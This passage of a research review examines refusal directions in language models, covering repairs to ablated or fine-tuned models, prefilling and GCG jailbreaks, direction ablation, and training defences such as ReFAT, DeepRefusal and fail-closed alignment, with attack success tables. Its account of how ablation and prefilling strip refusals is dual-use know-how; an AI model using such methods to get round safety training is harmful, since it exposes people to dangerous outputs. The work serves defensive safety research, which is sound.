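The models lost very little ordinary ability. With the safety prompt, MMLU scores changed by at most 0.3 points, and the models still complied with at least 99.4% of 512 harmless instructions.

Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that even uncensored models retain a latent safety direction. But the system prompt they used to find it explains what to refuse and how, so a model with no safety training might produce a similar direction just by following the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter Llama is better evidence that some safety training survived, since its safety rose from 65.8% to 88.9% even when the team found the direction without the prompt. The other three models became less safe when the direction was found this way.

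After the edit, the same Llama model gave safe answers to all the harmful instructions and complied with all the harmless ones. Pushing the model along the refusal direction involves no test for harm, so the difference probably came from the model's own ability to recognize harm.

The team also applied ROSI to models that already refused, which allows a rough comparison between restoring safety and adding to it. The next table shows attack success rates in percent for two models from the Llama 3.1 8B family.

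| Test | Instruct | Instruct + ROSI | Dolphin | Dolphin + ROSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN jailbreaks | 0.3 | 0.0 | 90.3 | 82.3 |
| HarmBench | 5.9 | 5.3 | 54.7 | 47.2 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 2.7 | 0.0 | 34.7 | 29.4 |
| WildGuardTest, plain | 0.7 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 14.3 |

The repaired Dolphin model scored perfectly on the 550 harmful instructions, but 82.3% of the DAN attacks still worked. Even plain requests from WildGuardTest succeeded 14.3% of the time. Recovered safety is far weaker than layered safety here, although the two models were also fine-tuned differently. The edit seems to have restored refusal of obvious requests but not the original Instruct model's resistance to disguised ones.

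### Transferring the original model's direction

If the original model is available, its own refusal direction can replace one drawn out with a prompt. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, used this approach on versions of Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Their method, SPECTRA, changes a layer's output h to

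h′ = h + α(r·Πh)r

where r is the original model's refusal direction. The matrix Π keeps the part of the output that lies in the dimensions most active on harmful prompts. SPECTRA therefore amplifies a signal that is already there. If r·Πh is 2 for a harmful request and 0.1 for a harmless one, then with α = 0.1 the edit adds 0.2 in the first case and only 0.01 in the second.

The original model's direction worked better than the fine-tuned model's own. In a test of a simpler version of the method, without Π, on the medical Llama, the original model's direction cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 31% to 4%, while the fine-tuned model's own cut it only to 25%. Chhabra and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the signal along both directions by about a quarter, but the original model's direction distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones much better at the last token of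 the prompt.

They also found that the weakening came almost entirely from earlier layers, which were sending a weaker signal to the edited layer, and hardly at all from changes to the edited layer's own weights. SPECTRA amplifies what remains of the signal but doesn't repair the earlier layers.

The full method worked best on Gemma, where the success rate for the finance version fell from 21% to 0% on plain requests and from 66% to 1% under GCG. On the finance version of Llama, GCG attacks still succeeded 47% of the time, down from 62%. The other four models had complied with at most 1% of the plain requests before the repair, so most of the study's results concern resistance to jailbreaks, not the return of lost refusals. The team also tuned the strength of the edit and the number of dimensions in Π for each model, so the results may look better than they would on a new model.

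SPECTRA raised false refusals on 1,000 harmless instructions by only 0.2 points on average. ROSI raised them by 7.5 points on the same models, a much larger increase than Abu Shairah and colleagues had found on the Dolphin models. General ability mostly changed little under SPECTRA, but the finance Gemma's BoolQ score fell from 91% to 86%.

The formula also implies that SPECTRA would do nothing for a fully ablated model. If ablation has removed r from everything a layer writes, the dimensions in Π have no component along r either, because the method derives them from the layer's outputs. So r·Πh is zero, and no value of α can amplify it. This kind of transfer can repair a model that has lost part of its refusal signal, but a fully ablated model needs a method that adds the signal from outside, as the activation patch does.

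### Copying back selected weights

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) also used the original model in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, but they copied back some of its weights instead of adding a direction. They defined the "harmful direction" as a model's average activation on harmful prompts, without subtracting the average on harmless ones. They looked for weights that, if restored to their original values, would bring the fine-tuned model's harmful direction closer to the original model's. In each of up to 20 rounds, they restored the 0.2% of those weights with the largest gradients.

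Copying back too many weights could erase what the model learned from fine-tuning, so the method includes an optional rollback step. The team used it when task performance fell by more than 5% in the first five rounds. After each round, rollback returns 20% of the restored weights to their fine-tuned values, choosing those that best preserve the model's average activation on harmless prompts.

Across 125 fine-tuned models, the share of harmful questions that received harmful answers fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task performance fell by 2.9% on average. Only nine models needed rollback. In one version of Llama 2 13B, rollback reduced the loss of task performance from 4.5% to 2.7%, while the harmful rate rose only from 0% to 0.14%. The harmful rate rose more in one Gemma 2B model, from 5.1% to 6.9%, while the performance loss shrank from 4.8% to 1.6%.

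The method also worked on five models that the team had fine-tuned only on harmful examples. Their average rate of harmful responses on one benchmark fell from 69.3% to 1.3%, with little change in general ability. So refusal can sometimes be restored after harmful fine-tuning, even if restoring one direction isn't enough.

Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a version of Llama 2 7B that gave harmful answers 56.4% of the time. They first added the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' harmful directions to its activations, which cut the rate to 20.1% but lowered its task score from 94.3 to 86.6. Copying back weights from the original model cut the rate to 0.1% and lowered the score only to 90.3. The lost refusals evidently depended on more than a shift along one direction, as Kabir and Tiganj's results with fine-tuned models also suggest.

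Copy-back is weaker evidence of what had survived in the damaged model, because it brings in parts of the original. With enough rounds, it could rebuild the original model. After fine-tuning, the cosine similarity between the models' harmful directions and the originals' was 0.40 to 0.82, and copy-back raised it to 0.97 to over 0.99. But the method selects weights to increase this similarity, so the rise mainly confirms that the optimisation worked.

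Some recovered models also became safer than the originals. Mistral 7B had a harmful rate of 35.5% on the same benchmark before any fine-tuning, and 1.8% after it was fine-tuned only on harmful examples and then recovered. In the main experiment, the recovered models' average activations on harmless prompts had moved closer to the original's harmful direction. Yang and colleagues think this shift makes the models reject harmful prompts that the originals mistook for benign ones. It could also make them reject harmless prompts, but the team didn't test this directly.

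### Would the repairs survive another attack?

None of these four repair studies ablated or fine-tuned its repaired models again. For ROSI, however, the algebra gives the result of a second ablation. Ablating s from a weight matrix multiplies the matrix by (I − ssᵀ), where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing by itself. Since s has length 1,

(I − ssᵀ)(W + α · s · mᵀ) = (I − ssᵀ)W

The right-hand side is what the same ablation would produce if ROSI had never edited the model, so ablation removes the whole repair, however large α is. The same holds for SPECTRA, because everything it adds also lies along one direction. A new direction estimated from the repaired model might not match the injected one exactly, and ablating it could leave some of the repair in place. But neither method adds a second way to refuse that could still work when the first fails. By contrast, a second ablation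 barely affected the Llama 3 8B that had learned safety from 16 probes.

Copy-back has no equally simple formula, but its recovered models probably share the originals' weakness. Before any repair, Yang and colleagues showed that pushing the original Llama 2 7B's activations away from its harmful direction and towards its harmless one raised the harmful rate from 0% to 72.6%. They didn't repeat this on a recovered model, but copy-back is designed to restore the same harmful direction.

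The effect of renewed fine-tuning is harder to predict. SPECTRA's push is proportional to the signal from earlier layers, so further training that halved the signal would also halve the push. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* provides the closest evidence on durability, though it used a different repair to the weights. That repair restored refusal in four models after harmful fine-tuning, but on Llama 3.1 8B it weakened under ordinary changes to the training and failed against an attack adapted to it.

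## Refusal in the first few words, and training to recover mid-answer

After the ROSI repair, the Dolphin model refused plain harmful requests but complied with most disguised ones. This would make sense if a model's first few words determine whether it refuses, because an attack then only has to get past those words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this problem shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and proposed a way to measure it.

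Refusals begin very uniformly. Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". If safety training mainly teaches such openings, an aligned model should differ from its base model at the start of an answer and resemble it later.

### Measuring token depth

Qi, Panda and colleagues paired each of the 330 requests with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken model. They fed these answers to the aligned model and the base model one token at a time. At each token, they computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions, which is zero when the predictions match.

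Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that complies. Before the answer begins, the aligned model gives refusal a probability of 0.98 and compliance 0.02, while the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The divergence is 0.98 × log(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.90), or about 2.16. Twenty tokens into the harmful answer, the aligned model gives refusal a probability of 0.03 and the base model gives it 0.01. The divergence is then about 0.013, and both models will almost certainly continue the harmful answer.

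In the Llama 2 and Gemma models the team tested, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found that it fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within 20 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B (*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*). So safety training still affects later tokens, but much less than the first few.

### How much the opening decides

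A base model with no safety training can look safe if someone writes the start of a refusal for it. Base Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the rate for base Gemma 7B from 85.4% to 1.0%.

This provides the control missing from the study by Guo and colleagues. On the same requests, their damaged Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate of 2.12% after a refusal phrase, which they took as a sign that the rest of the refusal had survived. Base Llama 2 has almost the same rate without any safety training. The models and judges differ, but a low rate after a refusal phrase is weak evidence that earlier safety training is still present.

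Prefilling, which means supplying the first tokens of a model's answer, can bypass its refusals. Llama 2 7B Chat refused nearly all of the harmful requests when asked directly, but the attack success rate rose to 42.1% when researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer and to 57.0% when they supplied 40.

Both results can hold for one model because the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose both are 0.9 before safety training, so the whole answer is 81% likely. If training cuts the first to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the answer becomes 0.09% likely. But if someone supplies the first token, the model still completes the harmful answer with probability 0.9.

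### Why training concentrates at the start

The training data partly explain this. Qi, Panda and colleagues point out that people rarely write an answer that starts to help and then refuses, so a model sees few such examples in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse at once almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it would say after one. Preference data have a similar bias. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the signal distinguishing preferred answers is often concentrated in their early tokens.

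A model may learn little from a refusal after the first few words, even if the refusal is long. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of the rest. The training signal for each word in supervised fine-tuning is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. A first word with a probability of 0.02 therefore gets a signal proportional to 0.98, while a later word with a probability of 0.95 gets one proportional to only 0.05.

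Their proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In the two base Llama models they measured, token probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. At that level, the proof's bound is too loose to rule out substantial learning. They acknowledge this gap and note that 0.5 is high for ordinary text, where many wordings mean the same thing. The measurements support the general argument more than the formal proof.

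Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion about training with human feedback. The paper proves that the training signal is concentrated where an answer's harmfulness is decided and disappears after that. If an answer will be harmful whatever the model writes next, changing the next token can't reduce the harm, so that token gets no training signal.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) offers some support for this account. It trains a model to assess the request before replying. The divergence then spreads across the assessment, peaks around the token that states the decision and fades afterwards. It seems to be concentrated around the decision, which comes first in an ordinary refusal.

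Bach and colleagues instead attribute the fading signal partly to the longer context behind later tokens, which they say dilutes the gradient. This is less convincing, because in a transformer the error at any token can reach the weights directly through the same number of layers. Their intervention is more informative. They lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote its answers. This cut the success rate of a four-token prefilling attack from 47.5% to 0.2% and changed most general ability scores by less than two points.

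The aligned model evidently still had some tendency to avoid harm after the harmful opening, though it was too weak to change the answer. But four tokens is early, and the result might not hold hundreds of tokens later.

### Safety-recovery examples

If the training data never show a model stopping partway through a harmful answer, an obvious remedy is to add examples that do. Qi, Panda and colleagues built safety-recovery examples from a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. The model trains only on the refusal. It is very unlikely to refuse at that point, so each example gives a strong training signal where ordinary refusals give none.

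The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time the refusal came immediately, and otherwise it followed 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, they mixed in harmless instructions paired with answers it had given before this fine-tuning. Llama 2 Chat already refused harmful requests, so this training added to its existing safety training. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

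| Harmful tokens supplied | Llama 2 7B Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

The model also diverged more from the base model at later tokens. The success rate of GCG, an attack that doesn't supply any of the answer, fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against a reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

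Lyu and colleagues tested whether extra refusals alone would have been enough by training the same Llama model on the same safety data in two ways, once with plain refusals and once with refusals that followed 50 harmful tokens. After training on plain refusals, prefilling attacks succeeded 75.3% of the time with 25 tokens and 84.3% with 100. After training on refusals that followed harmful tokens, the rates were 3.8% and 20.9%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the harmful openings, but the protection weakened when the attack was longer than the openings used in training.

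Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer openings in *Any-Depth Alignment*. When the answer began with 500 harmful tokens, the original Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on each of four benchmarks, while a version with recovery training refused between 47.0% and 61.3%. Some of the ability to recover carried over to openings far longer than 100 tokens, but an attacker could still defeat it about half the time.

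### Recognising harm late in an answer

A model that continues a harmful answer may still be able to detect that the answer is harmful. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested this by interrupting harmful answers and inserting the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. Zhao and colleagues had found a refusal signal at these tokens when they follow a harmful prompt. The inserted tokens often made the model stop and refuse, with no change to its weights. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of requests after 100 harmful tokens, but with the inserted tokens it refused over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate after 500 harmful tokens rose from nearly zero to between 79.2% and 93.6%.

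The team also trained linear probes on the activations at the inserted tokens. The probes distinguished harmful answers from benign ones with over 99.5% accuracy on held-out data and worked almost perfectly up to 2,500 tokens into an answer. Probes on the last token of the answer itself were substantially less accurate.

The probes might have partly learned to recognize a writing style, because a jailbroken GPT model wrote the harmful answers for both their training and the prefilling tests. But they also worked when jailbreak prompts led Gemma 2 to write its own harmful answers, cutting the prompts' average success rate from over 50% to 2%. The refusals triggered by the inserted tokens are further evidence, since they don't depend on a probe.

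It is less clear that the model continuously tracks harm as it writes. It can use the whole conversation when it processes the inserted tokens, so it may detect that the answer is harmful only at that point. In an example from Gemma 2, features linked to refusal were almost inactive during the harmful answer and became active at the inserted tokens. However, probes on the ablated Llama 3 8B had found a harm signal in the tokens of its answers when nothing was inserted.

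Refusal behaviour can therefore be limited to the first few tokens of an answer even though the information needed to recognise harm remains available throughout. Recovery training might then work largely by teaching the model to use this information at points where it would normally continue the answer.

### Deeper suppression in re-aligned ablated models

The results so far come from models that still had their original safety training. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, instead started from ablated versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. They compared ordinary DPO with DPO on a curriculum that moves from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages. A pair contains a safe and an unsafe answer, and it is easy if the ablated model's own answer is more like the safe one. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference model.

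To measure depth, the team took unsafe answers from the test data and calculated how much training had suppressed each token:

suppression = log p_ablated − log p_retrained

Across the whole answer, the curriculum produced about three times as much suppression as ordinary DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with ordinary DPO, which makes a token about 27 times less likely than before training, and 9.0 with the curriculum, which makes it about 8,100 times less likely.

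This is deeper safety in the sense that the model suppresses unsafe tokens more strongly late in an answer. But suppression grew by a similar factor over the whole answer and over these later tokens (2.7 times), so the curriculum seems to have strengthened it throughout the answer without shifting it towards later positions.

Suppressing one unsafe answer doesn't guarantee a refusal either, because the model may word the harmful answer differently. The next table shows the success rate, in percent, of prefilling with 20 harmful tokens.

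| Model | Ablated | After ordinary DPO | After the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.2 | 41.6 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8 | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 82.0 | 34.2 | 15.3 |

Even ordinary DPO gave the ablated Llama substantial protection here, whereas in the probe-training study it gave none. Differences in the training data may explain this. Kumar and colleagues kept only the 11.8% of pairs in their two source datasets that had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. In one of those datasets, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe. When an ablated model fails to recover under DPO, the cause may therefore be poor training pairs rather than a lasting effect of ablation.

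The team also gave the original, non-ablated models the same curriculum training. On the plain requests in SORRY-Bench, these models gave harmful answers less often than the retrained ablated models in all three families: 3.8% against 20.6% of the time for Llama, 4.9% against 18.4% for Qwen3, and 3.3% against 6.6% for Yi. One would expect this if the original training still contributed. The team reports only one run for each non-ablated model and no prefilling results for them, so the study doesn't show whether safety reaches deeper into an answer when the curriculum training follows ablation or when it is added to intact safety training.

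### Protecting early tokens during fine-tuning

If refusal depends on the first few tokens, fine-tuning could remove it by changing only the model's predictions for those tokens. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful examples, its predictions for the early tokens changed most, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

Training on harmless data had a similar but milder effect. Training on conversation summaries raised the rate to 22.1% after ten steps, and only to 25.5% after more than 600. The team attributes this to large updates at the early tokens, which it says arise because the chat model tends to open with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training answers start directly with the summary.

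Their second remedy is a fine-tuning loss that limits changes at these positions. It multiplies each token's usual gradient by

weight = 2σ(β · log(p₀ / p))

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave the training token and p is its current probability. The weight starts at 1 and falls as fine-tuning makes the token more likely. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is 0.02 with β = 2 but still 0.89 with β = 0.1. The early tokens therefore almost stop changing while the later ones continue to learn.

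The team also used a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 2, in percent, with the two effects separated.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss with warm-up | Early-token loss | Early-token loss with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
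| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The new loss accounted for most of the improvement when models were fine-tuned on harmful examples. When they were fine-tuned on conversation summaries, warm-up alone produced nearly all of the improvement, and the new loss without warm-up produced almost none. This fits Kim and colleagues' argument that careful optimisation can prevent much of the harm from benign fine-tuning.

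It also matters which tokens are constrained. After harmful fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 86.2% with a weak constraint on every token and 0.5% with a strong one. But a model trained on grade-school mathematics with the strong constraint on every token reached only 2.1% accuracy, compared with 37.4% when the strong constraint covered only the early tokens.

The loss protects a model only if the person fine-tuning the model uses it. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can require this, but a developer who publishes open weights can't enforce it.

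### Does greater token depth bring durability?

Recovery training made Llama 2's safety training more durable even when the model was later fine-tuned with the ordinary loss. After fine-tuning on conversation summaries, the attack success rate was 2.1% with recovery training and 23.4% without it. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the rates were 55.2% and 88.9%. In a separate test by Bach and colleagues, recovery training cut the rate of harmful answers after benign fine-tuning from 21.4% to 4.4%.

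Neither experiment shows that token depth caused the improvement, because neither included a model trained on the same data with only plain refusals. Both also tested durability with plain requests, so a model could pass the test even if it had lost its ability to recover mid-answer.

That ability does seem to be fragile. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B on harmless instructions, then tested it by starting its answers with 100 harmful tokens. After only 50 training steps, its refusal rate on this test had fallen from 90% to 10%. Bach and colleagues found a similar gap between plain requests and prefilled answers when they compared ways of preserving safety during benign fine-tuning. Two existing defences, SaLoRA and Safe LoRA, kept harmful answers to plain requests at or below 11%, but prefilling still succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with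 47.4% before fine-tuning.

The Llama 3 8B that learned safety from probes is an even clearer example of token depth without durability, since it resisted prefilling but lost its safety to harmless conversations. Greater token depth accompanied durability in Llama 2, but it doesn't guarantee it.

The ability to recognise harm lasted longer than either kind of refusal. After 1,000 steps of benign fine-tuning, the probe from Zhang, Estornell and colleagues still detected over 99% of harmful answers 100 tokens into the answer. After harmful fine-tuning, it detected about 90% in Gemma 2. A developer could use this signal to monitor or retrain a model, but anyone running open weights can switch the monitor off.

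## Training refusal to survive the loss of its direction

Safety-recovery examples teach a model to refuse even after someone has written the start of a harmful answer for it. Developers can apply the same idea to the model's activations by removing the refusal direction while the model processes a harmful request and training it to refuse anyway. The finished model runs with nothing removed, but it should have learned a way of refusing that doesn't need the direction. Most of this work starts from instruct models that already refuse, so it produces layered safety.

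### Refusal-feature adversarial training

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that four kinds of jailbreak all shifted three models' activations for harmful requests roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks almost stopped working. Removing the direction during training might therefore simulate many attacks at once, without having to search for each one.

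Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, along with a similar number of harmless conversations. It removes the refusal direction from every layer with a set probability for each harmful request, but never for harmless ones. Because training changes the activations, ReFAT recomputes the direction every four steps. The table shows attack success rates in percent when the team ablated the direction at test time. "Refusals only" means training on the same data without removing the direction.

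| Model | As released | Refusals only | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

With its refusal direction ablated, the ReFAT version of Llama gave harmful answers 10.4% of the time, the same rate as the released model when not under attack. Training on extra refusals alone hardly helped Llama, so simulating the direction's removal during training accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

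The ablated ReFAT model often still sounds as if it is about to comply. Asked how to steal someone's identity, it opened with a jaunty remark about the old "don't do this" alert and then refused. The ablation seems to have changed the tone of the opening but not the refusal. Some GCG attacks still worked, and several of these pushed the model into Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied prompts.

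### DeepRefusal

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which combines simulated removal with safety-recovery examples. The method first finds one direction r in the original model that causes refusals when added and prevents them when ablated. Unlike ReFAT, it keeps this direction fixed throughout training.

It then ablates the direction at random places in the network:

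h′ = h − Q · M · r(r·h)

Q is drawn once for each layer and M once for each token within that layer. Each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the method ablates any given activation with probability p². At the team's preferred setting of p = 0.5, it ablates a quarter of activations. The pattern changes from batch to batch, so the model can't rely on the direction being present at any particular layer or token. The method also ablates activations for harmless requests.

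Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model has to refuse. The combined loss is

loss = 0.2 × (loss on refusals after a harmful opening) + 0.8 × (loss on examples without one)

Suppose the first term is 3.0, because a refusal is unlikely at that point, and the second is 0.5. The weighted total is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, so the harmful openings contribute more than half of it despite their smaller weight.

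Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal cut attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six attacks. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of ablation fell from 92.5% to 0.2%, and that of prefilling fell from 86.8% to 0.4%. But ablating Llama 2 7B's own refusal direction still worked 36.9% of the time, and an attack that hides requests in computer code worked on Mistral 73.5% of the time. MMLU scores barely changed, but scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell in all four families, from 6.89 to 5.94 for Llama 3.

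The two parts of the method protect against different attacks. When the team left out the harmful openings, ablation never succeeded against Llama 3, but prefilling succeeded 83.7% of the time. When they kept the openings but left out the simulated removal of the refusal direction, prefilling succeeded only 3.0% of the time and ablation 77.7%. Token depth and resistance to ablation can evidently be trained separately, and training one does little to improve the other.

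The team also varied p on Llama 3. The next table compares ablating the released model's refusal direction with ablating one recomputed from the trained model. False refusals are the percentage of 200 harmless prompts that the model declined.

| p | Activations ablated in training | Success with the old direction | Success with the new direction | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
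| 0.1 | 1% | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

At p = 0.3, the model had largely stopped depending on the old direction, but ablating the new one still removed most of its refusals. Training had moved refusal to a new direction without spreading it out, so a test of only the old direction would have made the model look nearly safe. Stronger pressure removed this weakness but caused many more false refusals. That increase makes sense if the model has to tell harmful from harmless requests without the signal that separates them best.

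When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training within their own method, as ReFAT does, ablation still succeeded 75.8% of the time, although recomputing should prevent this kind of relocation. They found that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. This seems hard to reconcile with ReFAT's results, and the two studies differ in too many details to say which is more typical.

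Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning from their study. DeepRefusal may be deep in the sense of token depth and internal spread, but its durability under fine-tuning is unknown. The probe-trained Llama 3 8B also resisted prefilling and ablation, but was not durable.

### Latent adversarial training and concentration

Latent adversarial training disturbs activations without aiming at the refusal direction. At each step, an automated adversary searches for the small change to the activations that does most to make the model misbehave, and the model is trained to behave well despite it. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that this training concentrated refusal in Llama 2 7B, although one might expect it to spread refusal over many directions.

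They took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, and applied singular value decomposition to the differences. This finds the direction that accounts for the most variation, then the direction that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. They also measured how many harmful requests each model still refused after they ablated its own refusal direction. All figures are percentages.

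| Llama 2 7B version | First component | Second component | Refusals left after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 49.4 | 4.8 | 20.4 |
| Adversarial training on input embeddings | 43.8 | 4.8 | 38.1 |
| Latent adversarial training | 54 | 20 | 16.9 |

After latent adversarial training, two components accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the ordinary model. Ablating the refusal direction computed from this model also suppressed refusal more effectively across the three versions than ablating the directions computed from the other two. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the training gave the model a cleaner representation of refusal, which is easier to find and therefore easier to remove.

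The evidence for the last step is weaker than the evidence for concentration. With 520 test requests, the gap between 16.9% and 20.4% could be chance. Also, most of the added concentration is in the second component, which quadrupled, while the first grew by only about 5 points. Removing one direction shouldn't become much easier when a second one has become more important. The study does show that training a model to withstand disturbances doesn't necessarily spread out its refusals. Adversarial training on the input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer) did better on both measures.

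### Fail-closed alignment

If a model can shift its refusals to another direction after losing one, a trainer can block the new direction too. Coalson and Hong (2026) built a method on this idea in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. In engineering, a fail-closed system denies access when a part breaks. Coalson and Hong argue that current models fail open, because losing one direction is enough to make them comply even when other refusal directions exist.

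The training runs for ten rounds. Each round uses optimisation to find a direction that currently controls refusal and adds it to a list. The model is then trained to refuse 5,000 harmful requests while every direction on the list is removed at every layer and token. To protect ordinary behaviour, the training also keeps the model close to its original predictions on harmless requests, where no directions are removed.

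Removing several directions takes some care if they overlap. Let r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 3, 5). Subtracting the component along each direction separately gives (−2.16, 0.12, 5), because the overlap gets subtracted twice. Coalson and Hong first replace the list with directions at right angles that span the same space, here (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and collect them as the columns of a matrix B. Then

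h′ = h − BBᵀh

gives (0, 0, 5), with nothing left along r₁ or r₂.

Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate was 1.6% for fail-closed training, 2.1% for latent adversarial training and 3.3% for DeepRefusal. The difference between the first two narrowly missed statistical significance. The fail-closed models also answered more harmless requests than models trained with either of the other methods.

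### How many independent routes?

Coalson and Hong tested the ten directions from Llama 3 8B in two ways. First, they added each direction to the activations for harmless requests, using only the part that earlier directions didn't cover. Five of the ten reduced compliance to below 80%, and three of those reduced it to below 10%. Six directions in Gemma 2 2B and four in Gemma 2 9B also reduced compliance to below 80%. So each model had roughly five directions that could cause refusals by themselves.

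They then ablated all ten directions together, and the attack success rate on harmful requests rose only from 0% to 1%. In a variant of the training that blocked just the newest direction in each round, five directions also pushed compliance below 80%, but ablating all ten raised the attack success rate to 97%. A model can therefore have several directions that each cause refusal when added, yet lose nearly all of its ability to refuse when they are removed together.

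The 1% result is the stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that the model has ten independent routes to refusal. If the model still refuses with all ten directions removed, something outside them must be producing the refusals. The last round trains the model with all ten removed. Directions six to ten were also almost inactive on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse by nonlinear means that a search for directions can't find. Showing that any one direction can produce refusal alone would require disabling the other nine and this unidentified mechanism.

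The model might also learn a shortcut, refusing whenever its activations have been ablated. The training ablates only harmful requests, so activations with no component along the listed directions always go with a refusal. Yu and colleagues observed that harmless prompts don't necessarily have values near zero along the refusal direction, so the missing component could serve as a cue. A model that learned this cue would refuse any request once ablated, whether or not it recognised harm. Asking the ablated model harmless questions would settle this, but the study reports no such test. The same concern applies to ReFAT, but not to DeepRefusal, which also ablates harmless examples. The shortcut can't explain why fail-closed models resist ordinary jailbreaks, since those don't remove the whole component along these directions.

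Spreading refusal over several directions did not reliably make models refuse once a harmful answer had begun. The training included no answers with harmful openings, and prefilling still succeeded against the fail-closed Llama 3 8B at least 83.5% of the time. It succeeded 5.5% of the time or less against the two Gemma models and Qwen2.5 14B, and the study doesn't explain the difference.

### A retest of the defences

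Coalson and Hong also computed new refusal directions for models trained with other defences and ablated those directions. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over two ways of finding the direction.

| Model | As released | Safety-recovery examples | Embedding training | Latent training | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
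| Llama 3 8B | 92.5 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 37.5 | 26.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 46.8 | 11.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.0 | 32.5 | 12.5 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 0.0 |

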